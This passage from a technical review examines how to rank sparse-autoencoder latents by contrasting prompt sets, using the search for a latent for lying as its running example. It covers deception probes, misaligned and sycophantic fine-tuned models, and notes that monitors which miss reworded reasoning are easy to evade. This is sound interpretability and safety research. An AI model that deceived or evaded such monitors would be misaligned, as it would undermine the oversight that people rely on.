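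A looser standard than that of Ma and colleagues would also let a latent respond to typical words, as long as those words don't fully explain its activations. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a language model to judge each latent from ten texts that activate it strongly. A latent passes if one concept is the best explanation for at least six of the texts and no rule about surface form is sufficient by itself. A detector for the exact phrase "First, I need to" would fail this test, while a latent for planning in the first person might pass. This standard suits a researcher who wants to know what a latent represents. Someone who wants to monitor a model with the latent has more reason to require the stricter standard, because a monitor that misses reworded reasoning is easy to evade.

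## When the concept is present in both sets of prompts

The simplest way to stop the word "lied" from topping the salesman list is to use it in the negative prompts too. A new negative prompt might be "The salesman knew the engine was cracked and could have lied to the buyer about its condition, but he told her the truth." The latent for the word now scores zero, as intended. But this prompt is still about lying, and the target latent may well respond to that. Suppose it fires on 85% of the new negatives at its usual strength of 2. Its average there is 1.7, against 1.8 on the positives. (These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.)

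| Latent | Mean on positives | Mean on new negatives | Difference | Difference before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "lied" | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Dense latent | 40 | 36 | 4 | 4 |
| Lying (the target) | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Car sales | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The target moves up to second place among these four latents, but in a real dictionary it would be hard to distinguish from latents that score as high by chance. With 100 prompts in each set, the standard error of the target's difference is about 0.09, almost as large as the difference. A latent that fired on a random half of all prompts, also at strength 2, would score above 0.1 about a quarter of the time. Among a thousand such latents, roughly 240 would outscore the target by chance. With about 350 prompts per set, the target's difference would reach two standard errors, but its expected score would still be only 0.1.

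The loss depends on how many negatives contain the concept. If a share $s$ of them do, and the target responds to those exactly as it responds to the positives, its score is

$$D = 2\,\big[0.9 - 0.9s - 0.05(1-s)\big] = 1.7\,(1-s)$$

Stray lies in a tenth of the negative prompts lower the score only to 1.53. The score drops much more when all the negatives contain the concept by design. Comparing firing rates instead of means doesn't help, because rates of 90% and 85% are also nearly the same.

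### Useful cancellation

Subtraction removes whatever the two sets share, which is usually its purpose. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) used it in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* to look for latents that represent negation. They wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in polarity, such as "He is happy with the price" and "He is not happy with the price", and ranked latents by their mean activation difference at the verb or other predicate. Latents for prices and happiness should mostly cancel, leaving those that respond to negation.

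They then steered three models with the top-ranked latents as the models translated sentences, and chose one latent per model. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, steering with the chosen latent turned affirmative translations negative, or negative ones affirmative, at least 91% of the time in each of four languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate ranged from 57% to 92%. The Gemma latent fires mainly on words like "not", the Llama latent on other words in a negated sentence, and the Qwen latent on both.

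The same pairs would be a poor way to look for a happiness latent, because both sentences mention happiness. The latent's activations would cancel out in the subtraction unless "not" reduced its activation.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) relies on cancellation in a similar way, but to build directions in activation space rather than to rank SAE latents. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, averaged the model's activation vectors for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all of them. This removes what the stories have in common, such as their narrative style. It would also remove a representation of emotion in general, which is harmless when distinguishing sadness from anger but not when looking for emotion itself.

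Sofroniew and colleagues gave a model twelve user messages, each evoking a different emotion, and measured its activations just before it replied. All twelve activated the "loving" direction, including messages about a break-in and a colleague who stole credit. The researchers suggest this happens because the model tends to reply with empathy. If so, both sets of prompts can share a concept because of what the model is about to write, even when a reader would not find that concept in the prompts.

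### Mentioning, denying and doing

A text can mention lying, deny that anyone lied, or itself be a lie. "The salesman read an article about lying" mentions it, and "the salesman did not lie" denies it. If the model plays the salesman and tells a buyer that a cracked engine is in perfect condition, its reply is a lie even though it contains no word for lying. Whether a latent's activation cancels in the difference between the two sets of prompts depends on which of these the latent responds to.

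There is fairly good evidence that a concept stays active in a model when the prompt forbids mentioning it. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) started with neutral requests, such as describing an arctic environment. They then added an instruction to include a white bear, not to mention one, or not to allude to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". They did this for 17 concepts and trained linear classifiers on Llama-3.1-8B's activations to detect each concept. The table gives the average classifier score, from 0 to 1, at the layer where forbidding the concept raised the score most.

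| Tokens averaged | Layer | Concept absent | Concept requested | Concept forbidden by name | Concept forbidden by description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens tied to the concept | 4 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| All tokens | 1 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

If a latent behaved like these scores, its activation difference would be about zero between requests and prohibitions, but 0.6 to 0.8 between requests and neutral prompts. Part of the effect must come from the name itself, since both instructions contain the words "white bear" and the layers are very early. The descriptions raise the score well above the neutral level without using the name, so the name can't explain the whole effect.

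The result also depends on which tokens are averaged. On the last token of the prompt, the effect of forbidding the concept peaked in the first few layers and then faded, while the effect of requesting it persisted through the middle and later layers. A search that uses the last token at a middle layer might therefore detect a difference that would cancel out in an average over all tokens.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude models wrote an unrelated sentence after being told to think, or not to think, about something such as aquariums. All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it, but most still represented it above baseline when told not to. When the prompt instead said "I often think about" or "I don't often think about" the word, the gap shrank or vanished in Claude Opus 4.1. Denials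 like the salesman's are closer to these statements than to instructions, so the concept is likely to cancel more fully in the activation difference.

Lengthening the prompt may not make the concept fade. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that a concept rebounds immediately after an instruction that forbids it, and more strongly when long or related text follows.

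All three studies measured something other than SAE latents. A classifier trained to detect a concept is not trained to separate requests from prohibitions, and an individual latent could be more selective. Templeton and colleagues report some latents that respond both to instances of a concept and to abstract discussion of it, for example to code with a security flaw and to prose about security flaws. Comparing such code with such prose would cancel out these latents' activations. Templeton and colleagues also warn that knowing about lies is different from lying.

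The evidence is mixed on whether a concept's latents activate when a model enacts the concept. DeLeeuw and colleagues found that most latents labelled as deception stayed inactive while a model lied in a game. If those latents respond to talk about deception, a search that compares lies with confessions could give them negative scores, because people who confess talk about having deceived someone.

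Other studies do find differences in SAE latents when a model deceives. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, one of the most responsive latents at layer 16 was active almost only when the instructions asked for truthful answers, and at layer 32 the pattern reversed. But the instructions differ in wording, so these latents might track what the model was told to do rather than whether it lied.

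*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains classifiers on a tighter contrast. The model pretends to be an honest person in one prompt and a deceptive person in the other, but its answer is the same in both, for example a statement about the blue whale. Because the statement is identical, its content and its truth or falsity cancel. The remaining difference comes from the instruction to deceive, so a latent for false statements would not show up in it.

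An SAE can also retain information about lies without having one latent for lying. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), classifiers trained on SAE latents for Gemma-2-27B detected deception about as well as classifiers trained on the original activation vectors, or slightly worse, on most datasets. So if the labelled latents don't activate, that doesn't mean the SAE has discarded everything related to deception. But a classifier can combine many latents, each of which may track only something that tends to accompany a lie.

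### Two completions of the same prompt

When the two sets consist of different completions of the same prompts, every latent's activations on the prompt tokens cancel exactly. An activation vector depends only on its own token and the text before it, so the model's activations on the prompt, and therefore the SAE's, are identical whether the model goes on to lie or tell the truth. Even a latent that made the lie more likely has a difference of zero on these tokens.

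Averaging over the whole text doesn't solve this, because the shared prompt contributes nothing to the difference and dilutes the average. If the prompt has 300 tokens and each completion has 100, the average difference is a quarter of its value on the completions alone. This may partly explain why the 43 latents that distinguished concealment from confession disappeared when the average covered the whole conversation. Searching only the completion tokens avoids the dilution, but the completions use different words, which brings back the surface cues.

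To separate the completions using the prompt tokens, a researcher has to ask how each latent affected what came next. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, did this at OpenAI. Let $L$ be the model's log-loss on a completion, which is lower when the model considers the completion more likely. Let $a_t$ be the activation vector at prompt token $t$, $d_i$ the decoder direction of latent $i$, and $\bar a$ the average activation vector over a large collection of prompts. The ideal measurement would replace the amount of $d_i$ in the vector with its average amount and see how much the loss rises. If $d_i$ has length 1, the rise is

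$$L\big(a_t + [(\bar a - a_t)\cdot d_i]\,d_i\big) - L(a_t)$$

If the loss rises, the latent was making the completion more likely. But this takes a separate run of the model for every latent, and their SAEs typically have 2 million. Attribution approximates all of these changes from the gradient $g_t$, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as $a_t$ changes:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

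The right-hand factor is how far the activations exceed their average in the latent's direction. The left-hand factor is how strongly a push in that direction would lower the loss. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average $\delta_{i,t}$ over the prompt's tokens for a completion with the unwanted behaviour, do the same for a completion without it, and subtract. Because $a_t$ is the same in both cases, the difference for a prompt of $T$ tokens can be written as

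$$\Delta_i = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)\,\big((g_t-g_t')\cdot d_i\big)$$

where $g_t$ belongs to the unwanted completion and $g_t'$ to the other one. Only the gradients differ.

Suppose a one-token prompt has 3 units more of a latent's direction than average. The gradient along that direction is −0.2 for the lie and 0.1 for the truth. The attributions are 0.6 and −0.3, so the latent scores 0.9, although its activation difference is zero. A latent with the same activity but a gradient of −0.2 for both completions scores zero, because it makes both equally more likely. Attribution therefore also cancels out some latents, but they are those with equal effects on the two completions rather than those with equal activity.

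Their first case study used a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, which had also become misaligned on other subjects. They sampled 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions from the same prompts, and kept the 100 latents with the largest attribution difference. Many had directions related to words such as "fraudulent", "hacker" and "immoral". The second study used 148 pairs of completions from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

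To test the latents, they steered with each one and had GPT-5 grade the new completions. They subtracted latents from the misaligned model to see whether its behaviour improved, and added them to a separate aligned model to see whether it got worse. In both studies, the attribution list contained more latents with an effect than a comparison list of the 100 latents with the largest activation differences, and its average effect was larger.

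The comparison list came from activation differences between the misaligned and aligned models, as in OpenAI's earlier search for persona latents, rather than between the two completions. The result shows that attribution within one model was better than comparing activations across two models at finding latents that steer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't report results for a mean activation difference over the completions' own tokens, so the test doesn't show how much better attribution would do than that method. The test also favours attribution, because attribution and steering both concern effects on output. They make the same point and call the result unsurprising.

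The same latent came first on the attribution list in both studies. It also produced each behaviour more strongly than any other latent, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Its most activating texts were long political arguments, but steering with it made the model aggressive and incendiary, so the researchers named it the "provocative" latent. Someone looking for undue agreement with users would probably have passed over a latent that seemed to be about political commentary.

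### Representing a concept and driving the output

Attribution measures a latent's causal effect on the model's output, which may not be what someone running a concept search wants to know. A model may represent the salesman's lying in a latent that has little effect on the next words. Attribution might give that latent a score near zero, even though a researcher who wants to know whether the model recognises lies needs to find it.

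Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) present evidence in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the same latent often does not play both roles. They distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the text it writes. They give each latent an input score and an output score, both based on the tokens that its direction promotes most when projected onto the model's vocabulary. The input score measures how well those tokens match the text on which the latent is active, and the output score measures how well they match the effect of steering with it.

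Arad and colleagues found that few latents had both high input scores and high output scores. When they removed latents with low output scores, steering improved by a factor of two to three and matched supervised methods. They tested only Gemma 2 models, so the proportions may differ in other models. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, across several tasks and steering methods, that picking the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer.

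A search by mean activation difference on prompts is likely to favour input features, because it measures only a latent's activation. This suggests another explanation for a failed intervention by DeLeeuw and colleagues, in which turning latents labelled as deception up or down didn't stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying about its role, even though the same method could stop it from mentioning bananas. The deception latents could be input features that correctly represent deception in text but have little to do with producing it. Wrong labels would explain the result equally well.

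The same latent can both respond to a concept in the input and affect how the model expresses it in the output. Nguyen and colleagues used a mean activation difference to select candidate latents, including negation latents that respond to negated text and change the polarity of the translation. Translation may make this overlap more likely than usual, because the model has to preserve the input's meaning in its output.

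A low attribution score can have other causes. The approximation assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant as the latent's activity moves to its average. If the model's response has levelled off, the gradient is close to zero even when removing the latent would matter a lot. The score also covers only the sampled completions, so a latent that matters for one kind of lie may have no effect on the lies in the sample. Finally, attribution uses the gradient of the loss on the exact words of each completion. If the unwanted completions tend to start with "You should", it may rank a latent for giving advice highly, just as a mean difference would rank a latent for a word highly.

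The two methods therefore work better together than as substitutes for each other. If a latent has a high activation difference but no attribution, the model may represent the concept without using it. A latent with high attribution but no activation difference may be active on both sets of prompts because of the text they share, and so cancel out in the subtraction.

### When added context switches a latent off

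Designing negatives that share their background with the positives assumes that the background doesn't affect the target latent's firing. Cancellation reduces $D$ by raising the target's firing rate on the negatives, but added context can also reduce $D$ by lowering the target's firing rate on the positives.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* tests this with the simplest possible additions. It takes a noun in the sentence "This is a shovel", then adds up to five compatible adjectives, such as "yellow". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents for the noun should stay on while new ones join them. The experiment compares the latents active on the noun's own tokens before and after the addition, in 200 sequences of this kind. If $A_0$ is the set active on the bare noun and $A_k$ the set active after $k$ adjectives, the share lost is

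$$R_k = \frac{|A_0 \setminus A_k|}{|A_0|}$$

This share was typically between 20% and 60%. It rose with the number of adjectives, most steeply for the first two, and was often higher in deeper layers. The pattern held across models from four families, including Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

In the salesman example, suppose added detail switches the target off in 40% of the positive prompts where it would otherwise fire. Its firing rate falls from 90% to 54%, and its score falls from 1.7 to 0.98, even if the negatives contain no trace of lying. This is only an illustration, because $R_k$ covers all the latents active on a noun, and a latent for the object itself might be more stable than the rest. Some of the lost latents might respond to a noun that directly follows "a", and these should switch off when an adjective comes between the two. Automatic descriptions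 also fit the lost latents slightly less well than those that stayed on, which suggests some of the lost latents are not ones a researcher would look for by name.

The information sometimes remains in the model. Applied to earlier layers, the same SAE detected up to about 60% of the lost latents in the middle of Gemma 3 270M, usually on the noun itself. A search at an earlier layer might therefore find a latent that a search at the original layer misses. At the layer where they disappeared, about 80% of these latents had inputs close to zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative ones. Their inputs seem to have faded rather than been suppressed by the adjective.

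One possible explanation is absorption, in which a latent for something specific activates in place of a more general one. "Yellow shovel" might activate a latent for yellow tools and leave the latent for shovels silent. But the Gemma 3 SAEs, which are of a type designed to reduce absorption, lost latents in much the same way as the others. Overlap between the directions of different latents also seems too weak to account for the losses. In SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest activations, some loss is unavoidable because each new latent that enters the top $k$ displaces another.

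## Latents that outrank the target because they are large or frequent

Putting the word "lied" in both sets of salesman prompts removed the latent for that word from the ranking, but the dense latent still scores 4 because its average activation rises from 36 to 40, only about a tenth. The target goes from almost always off to almost always on but scores only 1.7. At the same firing rates, it would have to fire at a strength of 4.7 instead of 2 to match the dense latent's score.

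This problem can affect many searches. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers SAEs for the Qwen models, cites four papers that choose steering latents by the largest differences in average activation.

A latent's scale is also partly arbitrary. Doubling its encoder direction and offset while halving its decoder direction doubles its mean activation difference but doesn't change the vectors the SAE reconstructs. The penalty doesn't change either, because it multiplies each activation by the length of the latent's decoder direction. Fixing every decoder direction at length 1 removes this ambiguity, as does multiplying each activation by the length of its latent's decoder direction before ranking.

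If activations are averaged over tokens, the sum $\sum_i D_i d_i$ is exactly the difference between the two sets' average reconstructed vectors. $D_i$ therefore measures how much latent $i$ contributes to the shift in the model's activations. But a researcher looking for a concept usually wants to know how reliably a latent distinguishes the two sets, and a latent can do that perfectly even if its activations are small.

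### Scores that ignore scale

Cohen's d divides the difference by the typical spread within each set. If $s_i^+$ and $s_i^-$ are the standard deviations of latent $i$'s pooled activation on the positive and negative prompts,

$$d_i = \frac{D_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_i^+)^2 + (s_i^-)^2\right]}}$$

A latent that fires on a share $p$ of prompts at a fixed strength $m$ has a standard deviation of $m\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The target's standard deviation is 0.60 on the positives and 0.44 on the negatives, which combine to 0.52, so its d is 1.7/0.52, or about 3.2. The strength $m$ cancels because it scales both the numerator and the denominator. If the dense latent has a standard deviation of 10 in both sets, its d is only 0.4.

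ROC-AUC is the AUC used earlier, with ties between a positive and a negative prompt counted as half. The firing-rate difference, $p_i^+ - p_i^-$, does not depend on how strongly the latent fires. For a latent that always fires at the same strength, the AUC is ½ plus half the firing-rate difference.

The table shows all four scores for the original salesman prompts. It assumes that the "lied" latent has a standard deviation of 1 on the positives and that the dense latent's activations are normally distributed. The last row shows one of the five narrower latents that lying might be split into, each firing on 18% of the positives and 1% of the negatives.

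| Latent | Raw difference | Cohen's d | AUC | Firing-rate difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "lied" | 5 | 7.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dense latent | 4 | 0.4 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Lying (the target) | 1.7 | 3.2 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| One narrower lying latent | 0.34 | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.17 |

All three alternatives move the target above the dense latent, but "lied" stays in first place.

AUC still favours frequent latents. A latent that fires on 18% of the positives can't score above 0.59 even if it never fires on a negative, because most comparisons are ties between two zeros. The dense latent therefore ranks above the narrower lying latent, even though the dense latent's activations on the two sets overlap heavily.

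Cohen's d has the opposite weakness and can rank a latent too highly because its activation hardly varies. A latent that averages 0.50 on the positives and 0.48 on the negatives, with a standard deviation of 0.005, has a d of 4 and would outrank the target. A difference that small could easily come from something like prompt length.

With few prompts, d can also be high for rare latents. If each set has ten prompts, a latent that fires on two of the positives and none of the negatives has a d of about 0.7. A latent that fires on a random 5% of all prompts will score at least this high about one time in twenty, so a thousand such latents would add roughly 50 false candidates to the list. The narrower lying latent should also fire on about two of the ten positives, so it would be hard to distinguish from them. Ranking by the ratio of firing rates is worse, because any latent that fires once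 on the positives and never on the negatives has an infinite ratio.

The firing-rate difference misses a latent that differs between the two sets only in how strongly it fires. For example, a latent that activates at 5 when someone lies and at 0.1 on all other text has a firing rate of 100% in both sets, so its score is zero.

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, uses a more principled comparison of firing rates, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It measures how much one learns about which set a prompt came from by checking whether the latent is on:

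$$j_i = H\!\left(\frac{p_i^+ + p_i^-}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_i^+) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_i^-)$$

Here $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability $p$. The "lied" latent provides the full 1 bit, the target 0.62 and the dense latent none. The same difference in firing rate provides more information when the rates are low. A latent that fires on 5% of positives and no negatives provides 0.025 bits, 14 times as much as one that fires on 50% of positives and 45% of negatives. This extra weight is reasonable with thousands of prompts, but with ten it brings back the problem of rare latents.

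The choice of score doesn't always change the conclusion. Ma and colleagues got qualitatively similar results when they repeated their search for reasoning latents with AUC and with firing-rate ratios instead of Cohen's d.

### Pooling can shrink or inflate a latent

All these scores take one number per prompt as input, so activations must be pooled across tokens before any of them can help. Suppose a latent fires at strength 10 on only one token of a 50-token prompt. Its pooled activation is 0.2 under the mean and 10 under the maximum or the sum. Under last-token pooling it is zero, unless that token is the last one.

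Mean pooling therefore favours latents that stay on for many tokens, such as those for topic or style, over latents for something that happens at one point in the text. Counting firing rates by token has the same effect. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) computes the share of all tokens on which each latent is active, for positive and negative sentiment. A latent that fires on one token in each 50-token positive prompt, and never on negative ones, would have a firing-rate difference of only 0.02.

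Taking the maximum over tokens avoids this dilution. *From BoW to CNN* (2018), a survey of image texture classification, cites a theoretical analysis by Boureau and colleagues in which maximum pooling appeared well suited to sparse features. But a single stray token can give a latent a high maximum, and longer prompts contain more of them. A latent that fires on a random 1% of tokens will fire at least once in 39% of 50-token prompts and 87% of 200-token prompts. If the positive prompts are longer than the negative ones, this latent will look like a good candidate.

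Sums are even more sensitive to length. If the positive prompts have 60 tokens and the negative prompts have 50, a latent with an activation of 1 on every token has a difference of 10. A latent that fires once at strength 10 in every positive prompt and never in the negative prompts has the same difference. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) keeps only the $N$ largest activations on each token before summing. This reduces noise, but if $N$ is small, larger latents can take all $N$ places on every token, and a small target then has a sum of zero.

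In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied whether models see connections that the evidence doesn't support, for example between two ambiguous events at work. They compared the original prompts with versions that included a reminder to be careful about such inferences, summing each latent's activations over the prompt. Because the reminder made the prompts longer, they repeated the analysis with mean pooling and reached similar conclusions. In the task about ambiguous events, latents for analysis and causal reasoning became more active with the reminder, and latents for details of the scenario became less active.

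Agreement between the two kinds of pooling is reassuring but not decisive, because mean pooling has its own length bias. Adding a reminder lowers the average of every latent that responds only to the scenario, even if its activations on the scenario don't change. The third analysis was a better test. It replaced the reminder with unrelated instructions of about the same length and found smaller or inconsistent shifts, so length alone can't explain the result.

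Mai and colleagues also steered a Llama model with the ten latents whose summed activations differed most. The model's average rating of how connected the events were fell from 5.94 to 4.48 on a seven-point scale. Steering with ten randomly chosen latents, each by its own activation difference, lowered the rating to 5.31, which is over 40% of the drop produced by the top ten. The top-ranked latents had a larger effect than random ones, but the gap was smaller than the first result alone suggests.

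Using only the last token avoids both length biases. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) does this to find latents for chain-of-thought prompting, on the grounds that the model's state just before it answers strongly influences the answer. This makes sense for a concept that concerns the coming response but is riskier for one in the text itself. The salesman sentences end with "about its condition" and a full stop, and a latent that activates when the lie occurs may no longer be active by then.

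### Filtering out frequent latents

Another approach is to remove frequent latents from the ranking. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, did this after noticing that frequently active latents tended to dominate the difference between their two sets of prompts, although they had little to do with the task. Their method uses mean pooling and then applies three filters to the differences:

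1. Remove every latent that is active on more than 1% of text.
2. Remove latents whose highest activation is on the start token, the marker that opens every text. These often caused odd output when used for steering.
3. Keep only the few latents with the largest remaining differences. In the main experiments, this meant between one and eight.

An optimisation step then turns these latents into a steering vector. Each method's score is the product of ratings for the intended behaviour and for coherence. On nine tasks with Gemma-2-2B, this method averaged 0.47, the next best method 0.37, and the plain difference between average activation vectors 0.22. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, the lead over the next best method was smaller, at 0.40 against 0.35. These results don't show how much the filters contributed, because the methods also differ in how they build the steering vector. Soo and colleagues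 say they found it difficult to devise a metric for the filtering.

The filtered lists still contain some generic latents. For praise, the top latent is labeled as sentence starters and transitional phrases. It scored 3.1, ahead of a latent for positive feedback and encouragement at 2.1. For conspiracy theories, the fifth latent is labeled as occurrences of the word "the", probably because five of the ten positive examples begin with "The", compared with one of the ten negative ones. A density filter removes latents that activate often in general, but a latent for a surface cue can activate rarely in ordinary text and still separate the two sets of prompts.

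The filter can also remove the target latent if its concept is common. A latent for questions, first-person writing or politeness could easily be active on more than 1% of text. Whether the filter removes a latent also depends on the reference text, since a latent for Python code might be rarely active on web pages but active on most of a programming dataset.

The share of latents that a 1% threshold removes depends on the SAE. If an SAE has $k$ active latents per token out of $m$, the average firing rate is $k/m$. This is 0.2% with 32 active latents out of 16,384, but 2.1% with 64 out of 3,072. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compared three types of SAE with 32 active latents per token. The median latent fired on 0.24%, 0.43% and 1.10% of tokens, so a 1% threshold would remove more than half of the third SAE's latents.

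*ContextBench* (2025) is a benchmark for writing text that activates chosen latents. It discards latents active on less than 0.001% of text and those active on more than 2%, whose results would be hard to interpret. It then sorts the remaining latents into low and high density, using thresholds scaled to the size of the dictionary. A density filter for concept searches should probably scale its thresholds too.

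### What dense latents represent

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, present good evidence that dense latents are not just noise, which makes deleting them harder to justify. They define a dense latent as one active on more than 10% of tokens, ten times the threshold that Soo and colleagues used. When they removed the directions of one SAE's dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, very few dense latents formed. Removing the directions of the same number of other latents did not have this effect, so dense latents seem to reflect something in the model rather than a flaw in SAE training.

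Some of the dense latents they found track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. Others respond to parts of speech. If the positive prompts are longer or contain more verbs, these latents can shift a little on every prompt, like the dense latent in the salesman example. Many dense latents also come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, which represent the two ends of one scale. A ranking by absolute difference can list both latents, one because it rose and the other because it fell, so a single change takes up two places.

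A third kind of dense latent poses a more serious problem for a contrastive search. Sun and colleagues found pairs of dense latents whose meaning seems to depend on what the current text is about. One pair appeared to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

To test this, they steered the model with such pairs and asked a language model which latent's examples each completion resembled more. For the pairs they report, the judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. They can't rule out that these latents have a general meaning that is hard to describe.

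If the salesman prompts all share one setting, a latent like this might separate honest from dishonest sales and look exactly like a latent for lying. Cohen's d would not reveal the problem, because the separation would be real on these prompts, but testing the latent on lies in unrelated settings would reveal it. A density filter would remove the latent, but it would also remove latents for any common concept the researcher wanted to find. Flagging frequent latents, or comparing the rankings with and without the filter, is safer than deleting them automatically.

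### Using the ranking to clean up a steering vector

How much a bad ranking matters depends on how the researcher uses it. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a similar contrast to clean up a steering vector. They start with activations from a small set of examples, which contain irrelevant differences as well as the concept. They encode these activations with an SAE, emphasise the $k$ latents that best distinguish positives from negatives, and reconstruct the activations. They then compute the steering vector from the reconstructions, either as a difference of averages or with a linear classifier. This raised steering success by 4% to 16% across six concepts.

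If $k$ is in the thousands, it hardly matters whether the target ranks third or three-hundredth. But the method of Soo and colleagues keeps at most eight latents, so a handful of dense ones could exclude the target. The improvement in steering is therefore evidence that the top $k$ latents together contain much of the concept, but not that the first ten would help someone identify it.

Morise compared his method with his own implementation of a method that ranks latents by the difference in activation divided by the standard deviation. He used each to make a model ask a particular type of question, such as one about causes or alternatives. His method did better on six of seven types with Llama-3.1-8B. But it also accounts for how each latent's direction affects the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking statistic.

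In a separate test, he contrasted harmful and harmless responses. The standardised difference favoured latents whose firing rates differed clearly between the two. His method also selected many latents with similar rates, and six of its top ten fired on phrases such as "It's important" rather than on anything to do with safety. His method nevertheless improved safety ratings the most. This fits the proof in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) that differences in activation don't in general determine a latent's effect on the output.

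### Ranking by direction

Researchers can also rank latents without measuring their activations. They average the model's activation vectors over each set, subtract one mean from the other to get a direction $\delta$, and rank each latent by the cosine similarity between $\delta$ and its decoder direction $d_i$. A latent's own scale doesn't affect its rank, because cosine similarity ignores the length of $d_i$.

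But the large latents have already shaped $\delta$. If the decoder directions all have length 1 and the SAE rebuilds the vectors perfectly, then

$$\delta \cdot d_i = D_i + \sum_{j \neq i} D_j\,(d_j \cdot d_i)$$

If the directions are also at right angles, the sum on the right is zero and the ranking is the same as for the raw difference. In the salesman example, the cosines would be 0.75 for "lied", 0.60 for the dense latent and 0.26 for lying.

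In a real dictionary many directions overlap, which can raise the scores of latents that split a concept between them. If the five narrower lying latents have cosines of 0.5 with one another, each one's score rises from 0.34 to 1.02 because of the other four. Overlap can also promote an irrelevant latent. A latent with a cosine of 0.5 to the "lied" latent gains 2.5 from the overlap, even if it never fires on the prompts. Anyone using this ranking should check that the top latents are active on the prompts.

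### Massive activations

In some models, a single direction accounts for nearly all the variation in the activation vectors. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the vector on a few tokens, often the start token. They help the model direct attention to those tokens when attention isn't needed elsewhere. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that, across ten models, 70% to 99.9% of the variance at a middle layer lay along this direction.

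An SAE has to reconstruct this direction and can do so in many ways. Suppose a vector extends 1,000 units along it. One latent pointing in that direction could fire at 1,000, or two latents pointing 60 degrees to either side could both fire at 1,000. Each of the two would contribute 500 units along the direction, and their sideways parts, 866 units each, would cancel. Limiting only the number of active latents doesn't favor the first solution if the SAE has latents to spare. Delisle and Tan use the term "tiles" for latents that jointly reconstruct a direction in this way. Each training run finds a different set of tiles because the sideways parts can point anywhere as long as they cancel.

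Removing one tile leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which badly distorts the rebuilt vector. Tiles therefore rank very high by ablation damage, the increase in the model's prediction error when a latent is set to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no close match in a second SAE trained on the same data, whereas about 27 would be expected among 50 latents chosen at random. Each model had only 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of the latents in use.

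Some SAEs largely avoid this problem. In the two Gemma models, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance, 87% and 92% of the top 50 latents recurred. For SAEs with a penalty on the size of activations, like the one described at the start, 95% to 100% of the top 50 recurred in the eight models tested. Two tiles at 1,000 incur twice the penalty of one aligned latent, so the penalty discourages that solution.

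Tiles might also fill the top of a contrastive list, but this is an inference, because Delisle and Tan did not rank latents by mean activation difference. It would require an SAE without a penalty on activation size, a model with a dominant direction, and two sets of prompts that differ in their average position along that direction. Prompt length alone could make the averages differ. If a tile fires at 1,000 only on the start token, its mean is 20 on a 50-token prompt and 16.7 on a 60-token prompt. With the shorter prompts as positives, it would score 3.3, nearly twice as much as the latent for lying. Differences in prompt length may also explain how latents for the start token got into the difference vectors of Soo and colleagues, since the model's activations on that token are the same in every prompt.

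The start token would cancel exactly if the lengths were equal, and it would also cancel under sum or maximum pooling. Ranking by cosine similarity does not solve the problem, because a small shift along the dominant direction could make up most of $\delta$.

One of Delisle and Tan's results suggests that scores which ignore scale are less vulnerable. They compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained after removing the dominant direction, using the 20 latents that carried the most information about the labels in four text-classification datasets. In every model, the average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. Tiles apparently didn't displace enough useful latents to affect accuracy much, although the test provides little evidence about a ranking by raw differences.

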